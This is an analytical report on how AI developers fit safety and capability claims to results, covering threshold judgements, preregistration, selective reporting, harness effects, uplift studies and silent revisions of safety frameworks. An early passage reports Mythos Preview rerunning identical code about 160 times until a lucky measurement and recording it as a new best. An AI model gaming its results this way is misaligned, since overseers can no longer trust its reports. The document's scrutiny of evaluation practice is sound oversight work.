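The verdict rested mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's impression that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing employees, which he or she formed by talking to them and watching their work. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgement was "inherently difficult" to make legible, and gave examples of the model's failures instead. In one, Mythos Preview finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code until it got a lucky measurement, which it recorded as a new best. Preregistration is meant to prevent this fault. The example shows that the model can do poor research, but not how often it does, because Anthropic picked cases that it considered representative and easy to share.

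Over the summer, Anthropic applied its usual comparison with Mythos 5 to this threshold too. It placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the threshold because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. It found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at research, but again judged the model not close to substituting for Anthropic's scientists and engineers. In September, it concluded in the Claude Opus 5.5 card that AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration.

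Anthropic had published its threshold, a factor of two, before it assessed Opus 5.5, but it still had to judge whether any acceleration had lasted and how much of it came from AI. Suppose progress now runs at 2.2 times its old pace. If it would have run at 1.3 times the old pace without AI, then AI accounts for a factor of about 1.7, which is below the threshold. If it would not have sped up at all without AI, then AI accounts for the full factor of 2.2, which is above the threshold. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without its models, so setting an exact threshold does little to constrain the verdict.

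### Acting as if the model were dangerous

A developer that cannot rule out a capability can apply the stricter safeguards anyway. This precautionary classification makes an uncertain verdict matter less. Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" with Opus 4.6 and prepared the kind of sabotage risk report that AI R&D-4 would have required. It had already promised such reports for frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5, to comply with its framework without having to settle hard cases. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. It applied filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive and limited who could be exempted.

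A simple calculation shows why this is attractive. Suppose a dangerous model released without safeguards causes 1,000 units of expected harm. Safeguards prevent 90% of that harm but cause one unit themselves, mostly by blocking research. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected harm is 1,000q without safeguards and 1 + 100q with them, so the safeguards are worth having whenever q is above about 0.11%. An expert who puts q at 5% and another who puts it at 60% can therefore agree to use the safeguards without agreeing on q.

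But they still need to know whether the filters work. At q = 60%, the expected cost is 61 units if the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm and 541 if they prevent only 10%. Classifying the model as dangerous does not show which figure is closer to the truth. The developer has to show this separately, by having capable people try to get past the safeguards on the model it will release. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged its protections good enough to make the risk "very low but not negligible". But because it was not releasing the model generally, it would reward people for finding weaknesses in other, publicly available models instead. Evidence about one model's filters applies to another model only if both have similar filters and attackers can do similar things with both models.

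Precaution is also easiest when the stricter safeguards already exist. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic needed a security standard it already met and a written argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. In the Opus 4.6 card, the company expected to need significantly stronger safeguards at the next level, AI R&D-5, but had not yet worked out detailed commitments. A developer can't apply safeguards it hasn't designed, so at that level it would have to rule the capability out or hold the model back.

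Outsiders may also learn less about what the model can do. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that once safeguards are in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has reached a threshold, because less depends on the answer. This saves effort, but the model's underlying abilities would matter again if someone stole the model or bypassed the filters.

### Does timing count as evidence?

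Defenders of overall judgement can also draw on an old argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that the same data support the same claim equally well whether the claim came before or after the data.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, compare a scientist who builds a theory to fit all the data with one who builds a theory from some of the data and correctly predicts the rest. A theory with enough adjustable parameters can overfit, meaning that it fits every data point, including the random errors, and then fails on new data. A successful prediction is evidence that this has not happened. But the prediction adds little evidence if readers know that the first scientist guarded against overfitting, for instance by using Akaike's criterion. This scores a model by its log-likelihood minus its number of adjustable parameters,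 so an extra parameter raises the score only if it improves the fit enough. The first scientist's theory might then be better, because she used more data.

A developer that decides how to weight its tests after seeing the scores can adjust the weights to get the result it wants. Suppose Model M scores between 35% and 80% on six tests, and the threshold for their weighted average is 60%. Choosing the weights afterwards lets the developer produce any average between 35% and 80%. A colleague who knows why it chose those weights may find them sensible, but a reader who sees only the average can't check for overfitting. On Hitchcock and Sober's argument, that reader should trust the weights more if they were chosen beforehand. The timing can therefore matter to the public even if it makes no difference to people inside the company.

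*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues, 2020) is more sceptical. It argues that a statistical test is informative only if it captures what the theory implies, and that registering a poor test does not fix it. For example, Anthropic set pass marks for its research tasks in advance, but reaching them turned out to show little about whether a model could do a researcher's whole job.

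This argument is weaker when the same company controls the test and the conclusion. In ordinary science, rivals can point out that a test is poor whatever its result. A developer has most reason to notice a test's flaws when its model produces an unwelcome result, and Anthropic stopped relying on these tasks when its models began to pass them. Its published rule makes this less suspicious, because a pass was only supposed to trigger closer scrutiny, but the rule didn't limit what could count as scrutiny.

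Rubin (2020) argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that readers don't need to know when a researcher thought of a hypothesis. They can judge the finding from what the researcher discloses now, including the reasoning, the data and whether other sensible analyses give the same result. The survey for Opus 4.6 partly supports him. Because Anthropic disclosed the original five yes answers, readers can assess its reinterpretation and reject it if they disagree. They can't assess the officer's verdict on Mythos Preview this way because it rests on conversations and observations that outsiders never saw. Rubin's alternative to preregistration works only to the extent that the developer is willing and able to publish its evidence.

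Lakens (2019), in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science*, defends registration because it lets others judge how severe a test was. A test of a claim is severe if it would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. The follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey shows how a choice made after the answers arrive can make a test less severe. Suppose a model can replace an entry-level researcher, and 60% of staff would recognise this. If a company asks 16 of them and clears the model when fewer than half say yes, it wrongly clears the model about 14% of the time. If the company then calls everyone who said yes and nobody who said no, and each person called has a one-in-three chance of backing down, it wrongly clears the model about 72% of the time.

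These percentages are invented. Anthropic had a good reason to query inconsistent answers, and it could have kept the benefit by deciding beforehand to interview all 16 people, or at least everyone whose answers were inconsistent, however they had voted. Lakens accepts in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024) that a departure can make a test more valid but less severe, and he wants readers to be able to weigh the two effects.

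### Telling judgement from rationalisation

An officer at one company may weigh the evidence honestly and conclude that a model is below the threshold. An officer at another company, with a release date to meet, may decide on that conclusion first and then find reasons for it. Both could publish the same paragraph, and if nobody recorded what each officer believed as the results came in, a reader can't tell whose paragraph to trust.

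This is the hardest problem for the third position, and better experts would not solve it. Suppose a developer would publish "below the threshold" 95% of the time when that was true and 80% of the time when it was false. A reader who began 50% confident that the model was below the threshold should be only 54% confident after reading the verdict. In the earlier example of a test fixed in advance, a pass left the reader 90% confident. The developer's experts might know far more than the test could measure, but the reader would gain little from their knowledge. thezvi raises a version of this worry about a real card in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreeing with the decision to release the model but describing the process behind it as "breaking down".

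Defenders can reply that a developer could record its experts' judgement without binding them to a rule. Before the tests, each expert would write down the probability that the model is above the threshold and what would change that estimate. They would update their estimates after each batch of results and give their reasons. The experts could still respond to a new form of cheating or a saturated test, and a reviewer could later see when they changed their minds and whether the evidence explains the change.

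Parts of this already exist. For Opus 4.6, an Anthropic team separate from the evaluators reviewed and criticised the capability report before the officer and the chief executive decided. Samadi credits the company with putting subjective judgement through a documented process that requires reports, approvals and outside comment. The AI Security Institute planned to go further by defining in advance which results it would treat as above a threshold, while revising its model of the risk as it learned more. Its evaluators evidently thought they could do this and still refuse to rely on automated tests alone.

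The reply is convincing only if someone outside the company can see the records, since otherwise the developer could show the ones that make it look careful and withhold the rest. The records would also have to address a question that stays the same long enough to be answered. In February, Anthropic wrote that models in the near future could, "with high probability", cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. This could have been a useful test of the company's judgement, but Anthropic adopted its new framework later that month and gave no verdict on the old threshold in any of the cards that followed.

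## How far claims can be fitted to results

A developer can fit a claim to its results without publishing a false number, by running a test several times, or in several ways, and reporting only the scores that support what it hoped to say. The more scores it can choose from, and the more they differ, the more this can distort the card.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a researcher runs several independent tests for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to show it anyway (a false positive). The chance of at least one false positive in k tests is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five tests, 43% for 11 and 64% for 20. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 11 tests, each one has to be significant at about the 0.45% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive just under 5%.

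Choosing which run to publish also distorts scores. Suppose Model M's true rate across the whole pool of questions is exactly 60%, which is too high for its developer to rule out the capability being tested. If each run uses a fresh random draw of 200 items, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent runs will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about five points, below the true rate. A developer that published only that run would typically report about 55%, and the model would appear to have passed.

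Under the stricter registered plan for Model M, a model with a true rate of 60% had less than a 3% chance of passing. The plan allowed only one run of the test, because running it ten times and keeping the lowest score would have raised that chance to nearly one in four.

These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. If the developer reuses the same 200 items, an unusually easy set raises every score together, leaving less variation to exploit. When every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, the average error from picking the lowest score shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The five-point error falls to just under four points with a correlation of 0.5, and to less than two with 0.9. If the model also gives identical answers every time, all ten scores are the same and picking the lowest adds no error.

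A company making a capability claim may be tempted to report the highest score. The best of Model M's ten runs would be about 65% on average, so a company could advertise that the model scores 65% on laboratory questions and also rule out danger on the ground that it scores 55%. Both would be real results from the same model on the same kind of test.

Rule-out claims are also easier to fit to results than capability claims, because there are many ways to make a model do badly. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate the combined effect of small shortfalls in many test settings, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode. If each of nine settings achieves 95% of what the best choice would, and the losses multiply, the test measures only 63% of the model's ability. A model that could score 80% would then score about 50% and fall below the 60% threshold, so the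 capability would be ruled out even though none of the nine shortfalls would look negligent. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so the figure is only illustrative.

An audit of academic papers that test language models found that, of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. System cards are a different kind of document, and the better ones report far more about their test settings. But if any document omits those settings, readers can't tell how hard the testers tried.

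### Eleven configurations and twenty models

To see how much freedom these choices give in practice, researchers need tasks with known answers. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, researchers used two such tasks and imagined a colleague who wanted a particular conclusion and could choose how to set up the model that would supply it.

In one task, each model labelled 100 scientific peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before the public had chatbots that could write them, so people presumably wrote all of them. The imaginary researcher wanted to show that AI-written reviews were common, and succeeded if the model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other task, each model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. The imaginary researcher claimed to have introduced a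 diet programme between the two days, and succeeded if the model picked the second day at least 53% of the time. There was no programme, and the second day was lower in about half the pairs.

The 11 configurations varied the wording, the examples, the randomness of the answers, and whether the model saw items one at a time or in batches of ten. Some nudged the model, for instance by describing the diet programme as promising, while others changed only a technical setting. The table covers all 20 models, 14 from before the researchers registered their plan and six from after it. It excludes combinations that gave too few valid answers.

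| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Usable combinations of model and configuration | 197 | 184 |
| Combinations that gave the wrong conclusion | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Models with at least one such configuration | 12 of 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Wrong conclusions that disappeared on the next model | 17 of 23 (74%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

A researcher free to choose among configurations could have got the wrong answer from most of the models, since 63% had at least one bad configuration for the reviews and 83% had one for the diaries. If the errors had been independent, these shares would have been about 75% and 95%. They were lower partly because errors clustered. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, labelled between 11% and 13% of the reviews as AI in all three batched configurations and none in the other eight.

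The last row of the table shows that a researcher who found a misleading configuration, registered it and then had to use it on the next model released would have lost the false result about three times in four. In the real registered test, the number of misleading combinations fell from seven on GPT-5.4 to one on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards. A researcher who waited for Grok 4.20 and then searched it without a plan fixed in advance could have found five misleading configurations. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

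The researchers added GPT-5.4 to the earlier group after registering. This late choice doesn't affect the conclusion. With GPT-5.3 as the starting point, all five misleading combinations would have disappeared.

The food diaries are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the bar of 53% is low. Someone who flipped a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach it 31% of the time, so chance alone could explain an error rate of 24%. If the errors were random, about three-quarters of them would disappear on the next model, which is what happened. The researchers chose the low bar to detect small shifts, and they report that a conventional 5% test would require 59%. Only two of the 184 combinations reached that level, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

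The peer reviews are more informative. If the errors had been random, at a rate of 12%, about 88% of them would have disappeared on the next model. Only 74% did, so some configurations probably gave misleading results on one model after another. An advance plan is better at preventing lucky results than at preventing biased prompts. A system card could have both problems, since a developer might repeat a test until it got a reassuring score or use weak prompts that understate what every model it releases can do.

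### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Real companies on Chatbot Arena had choices similar to those of the imaginary opportunistic researcher in the food-diary study. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had been testing several unreleased versions at once. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. The site published a score only for a model that the company went on to release.

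Singh and colleagues argue that this let a company test many versions, keep the one with the highest score and not disclose the others. They disclose that some of them work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the leaderboard. They did not see the private scores, so they estimated the benefit by simulation. Their estimates are hard to reconcile because they give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

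The company that runs the site disputed both. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much Singh and colleagues assumed the versions would vary. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the same calculation would give about 19 points with 1,000 votes, the minimum in the site's policy.

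Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a distortion. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, distinguishes picking a better model from picking a luckier score. If a company tests 27 identical versions, the best score is due to luck and will fall as new votes arrive. If the versions really differ, the company may have found one that visitors prefer, and publishing its score doesn't mislead anyone about that version.

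Singh and colleagues tested how much scores can differ by luck alone by submitting the same Cohere model to LMArena twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, but a company that picks the best of several scores takes advantage of this noise. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models ranked between them.

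LMArena also said that its policy stopped companies from simply reporting their highest test score, because LMArena published only the score of the model they released. This reply disappointed Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. A company can still use the scores to choose which model to release, and the public never learns the other models' scores.

LMArena's policy of September 2025 partly addresses this by marking a score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release, until enough new votes have arrived. A company can still use private tests to guide its choice, while the new votes provide a result that it couldn't have selected. A developer could likewise use any number of safety tests to choose a version, then test that version once on sealed items. If Model M's developer had 27 equally capable versions, gave each a fresh set of 200 items and released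 the one with the lowest score, that score would be about seven points too low on average, an error that the sealed test would remove.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple but unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. In the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

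| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That comparison, like the 99.9% score, came from the Provider Adapter harness. The 99.9% was the best of six scores in that harness, but picking the best added little, since the six averaged 98.3%. The harness mattered far more, since the best scores in the two harnesses were 37 points apart. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports a similar effect for Claude Opus 5, which went from 30.2%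 to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

Both of Astra's main scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, to compare models under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter, with which Astra scored 99.9%, shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which any customer's software can also use. The 99.9% score is the better figure for a claim about what Astra can do at its best. To show how much Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, the fair comparison is 62.7% with the older model's 7.8%, because both scores came from the Standard harness. The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% nevertheless spread widely, and The Next Web acknowledges that its own coverage repeated it.

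If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, developers would have an incentive to report low scores rather than high ones. A developer that wanted to rule the ability out could report 17.5%, using the Standard harness and low effort, and describe both settings accurately. Those settings would affect the result more than any plausible statistical error. The o3 card's virology scores had a milder version of this problem, because an easier question format hid a difference between two models.

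OpenAI also changed other numbers in the announcement after publishing it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived copies and found that five measures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2%, and Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4%. The revision lowered Astra's reported rate from about a third of Sol's to less than a quarter, though the gap between them shrank from 8.0 to 7.4 percentage points. OpenAI later changed Astra's figure back to 4.2%.

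In The Next Web's view, the edits mostly favoured OpenAI, although some helped its competitors, including two higher scores for Anthropic models on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates of the performance users would get. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI said that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Two Stanford researchers complained that the system card gave barely any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of items. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a drop from 4.2% to 2% is larger than chance would produce.

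### What two uplift studies allow a card to claim

Uplift studies also give researchers choices in how to analyse the results. In January 2024, OpenAI published one of the first, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The volunteers answered questions about how to make a biological threat, and graders marked their answers out of ten. With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students.

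OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons and found no statistically significant difference. It concluded that GPT-4 offered "at most a mild uplift", but acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was among those who criticised the choice of test.

The critics had a point, because a Bonferroni correction makes each test stricter, which makes it harder for a drug company to show a benefit but easier for an AI developer to report no uplift. With 25 people in each group, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large effect (0.8 standard deviations) at the usual 5% level. Correcting for ten comparisons lowers the level to 0.5% and the chance of detection to just under 50%.

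Still, correcting for multiple comparisons is standard practice, OpenAI disclosed what the result would have been without the correction, and nothing shows that it chose the correction to get a null result. It could have avoided the dispute by naming total accuracy, or some other measure, as the main outcome before the trial. The results would justify reporting in a card that volunteers with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average and that the study was too small to determine whether the model was the reason. They would not justify a claim that GPT-4 gave no help. A non-significant result is not enough even for a claim of "at most a mild uplift", which also requires the largest effect compatible with the data to be mild.

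Hong and colleagues published a larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with language models or with only the internet, on five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had registered completion of the core of that work as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with the models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), and the difference was not significant.

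That result supports the narrow claim that, in this trial, models from mid-2025 did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the work. It doesn't show that the models were useless, because by the usual approximation the data are compatible with an increase of up to about six percentage points, which would nearly double a success rate of 6.6%. The trial would therefore meet the standard of a developer that, like Model M's, had registered ten percentage points as the smallest increase that mattered. When so few people succeed unaided, the developer should also register a limit on the ratio between the success rates with and without the model.

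The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a result that narrowly missed significance at the 5% level. With five independent tasks and no real effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance of a result this strong on at least one of them. Hong and colleagues did not present this result as their finding. They pooled the tasks in a further analysis, which they labelled post hoc, meaning that they had not planned it in advance. It estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

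A card could report this estimate with its label and interval, but it could not claim that the models raise success by 40%, because the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight decrease in success. A developer can still treat the estimate as a reason to keep its safeguards, so a card that gave only the null result would omit the evidence most relevant to that decision. The models in the trial were already old when Astra appeared, so a card could not apply either result to a later model without arguing that the later model was no more helpful than those tested.

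### Evidence that a developer did it

None of this shows that a particular company chose its safety results to suit itself. The arithmetic and the food-diary study show that selection can produce false conclusions. The count of Meta's private versions shows that the company had an opportunity to select, but outsiders could not see whether it chose the version it released for having the highest score or for other reasons. Astra's two scores show how much a legitimate choice can affect a result, and readers could see the difference because ARC Prize published both scores on the same day.

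The most direct evidence comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was well placed to hear about this, but he was leaving Meta on bad terms and had said that he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama. His account concerns capability scores, where a company wants high numbers, so it is only indirect evidence about safety tests.

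Outsiders could look for selection in safety claims by repeating the tests on new items. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 55% for Model M, and an independent group gives the model 2,000 fresh items and gets 60%. The gap is suspicious but weak evidence, because a single honest run of 200 items could easily be five points off. If the group rechecked ten such claims and found the published scores five points too low on average, the difference would be more than four standard errors, too large to attribute plausibly to luck. To rule out innocent causes that affect every test, such as a harness that elicits more from the model, the group would still need the developer's exact settings and ideally a log of every run, including unpublished ones.

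## Whether published thresholds stay fixed

A safety framework is the closest thing developers have to a public plan made before testing, because it sets thresholds for models that don't exist yet. But the company that writes a framework can change it, and has the most reason to do so when a model gets close to a threshold.

### Counting the changes that companies don't announce

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them, counting as a commitment any statement of what the company will, intends to or may do.

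Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose, or what follows from a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. Zhu then classified each material change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not how it changed. Otherwise it is silent. For example, Microsoft went from promising a discussion of its framework every six months to promising one every twelve. Its changelog called this "adjusting the update cadence", which Zhu coded as a partial announcement.

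The silent revision rate is the share of a revision's material changes that the developer doesn't announce. The strict standard counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient standard doesn't. Suppose Model M's developer makes ten material changes to its framework. It describes four clearly in the changelog, alludes to three and leaves out three. The rate is 60% on the strict standard and 30% on the lenient one.

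The real figures are close to these. Across the eight pairs for which a company had published some account, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which 134 were partially announced and 118 were silent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they don't enter the rates in this table:

| Material changes | Not identified, strict standard | Not identified, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
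| All | 64% | 30% |
| Thresholds and triggers | 60% | 18% |
| What follows from a result | 53% | 28% |
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 70% | 33% |
| Commitments strengthened | 52% | 30% |
| New commitments | 62% | 27% |

Companies usually mentioned changes to their thresholds, but often too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. In September 2025 it removed the number, replaced the dates with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI had promised to keep a model's dishonesty rate below one half on the MASK benchmark. In June 2026 it replaced that limit with general language about acceptable risk.

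Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting all of those as strengthenings would lower the share to about 48% of all material changes. This is probably too generous, since a new commitment can be trivial, but the companies were adding commitments as well as weakening them.

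The difference in visibility between weakenings and strengthenings is 70% against 52% on the strict standard, but it almost disappears on the lenient one. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening in some form as a strengthening, but less likely to say plainly what had changed. Google DeepMind's update from version 3.0 to 3.1 is the most extreme case. It had the lowest strict rate of the eight, yet the company clearly identified eight of its ten strengthenings and none of its six weakenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and suggests that people who write changelogs may just be more interested in the new parts.

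The study has serious limits. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and language models did all the reliability checks. Zhu, who had written the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disagreements. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material, but less well on whether the company had announced it. Their agreement scores on that question were 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about where a vague announcement becomes a clear one.

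When Zhu re-examined the disputed items, the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, so the lenient figure is much less secure. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the rates further, to 49% and 20%. The models used to code the data also came from Anthropic, whose framework supplied 165 of the 392 changes, though Anthropic's strict rate of 62% is close to the average. Zhu had no comparable figures from other industries and did not test whether changes cluster before model releases.

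### Commitments too loose to break

If a threshold doesn't constrain a developer, the developer has no need to change it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%.

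These scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal by some of the same researchers, so a low score partly reflects that a company organises its work differently from that proposal. But these limitations don't easily explain the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found. All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For major steps such as pausing development, most wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate", and often left it unclear who would decide.

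Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI announced this clause in its changelog, but the clause allows its standard to fall without any further change to the text. If several companies adopt such clauses, the least careful of them could lower the standard for all.

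Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They concluded that without a changelog and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Neither study examined the circumstances behind each change, which would require looking more closely at individual cases.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards could not keep up. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models.

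Accounts differ on how long this pledge lasted. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it stayed in the policy through version 2.2. Zhu dates the first retreat to version 2.0, in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the general pledge with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" without mentioning the change in its changelog. Both accounts are partly right, because version 2.2 still had a narrower commitment. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause the training until that security was in place.

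Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment too. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Even then, it will wait only while it believes it has a significant lead. The new version also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

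Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected, because its models now passed most quick biology tests but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Governments had been slow to act on safety. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels, since RAND had judged the strictest security standard for model files "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

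Ambiguity is the weakest of these reasons for dropping a pause. Anthropic had been applying the stricter safeguards in unclear cases and could have continued. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a better argument, which is about competitors. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. This argument depends on the others continuing regardless, and on the careful developer doing more good by staying in front than by stopping. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

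The timing of the change supports both sides. Anthropic changed the rule before having to obey it, which is better than changing it afterwards. But two weeks earlier, it had written in its online version history (Anthropic, 2026) that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, since Anthropic already had the required security, but the pledge would have mattered at the next level.

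thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that seemed reasonable to itself. thezvi nevertheless preferred an open break, writing that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer answers in a personal capacity that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. The policy had also warned that key commitments might go if other developers didn't make similar ones. On that view, outsiders who took the pledge as binding had misread it. This is a fair account of the text, but it also means that the old policy gave readers less assurance than its most quoted sentence suggested.

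Anthropic was open about the main change in version 3.0, but not about all the others. Its account of the revision runs to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count, yet does not disclose 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict standard, or 27 on the lenient one. One of those 27 is the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for most of its revisions, including some very small ones, but not for this one.

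### A footnote changed eight days before a release

Anthropic made a smaller change much closer to a launch. On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections meant to stop people stealing a model. Until then, the only insiders the standard had explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for or under pressure from a government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

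The new wording of the standard explicitly excluded threats such as a skilled engineer with no link to any government copying the model to sell it, which the old wording had not done. Anthropic could therefore announce "ASL-3 security" on 22 May and mean something narrower than the term had meant on 13 May. A reader who knew the term from the earlier version would have had no reason to look up a footnote.

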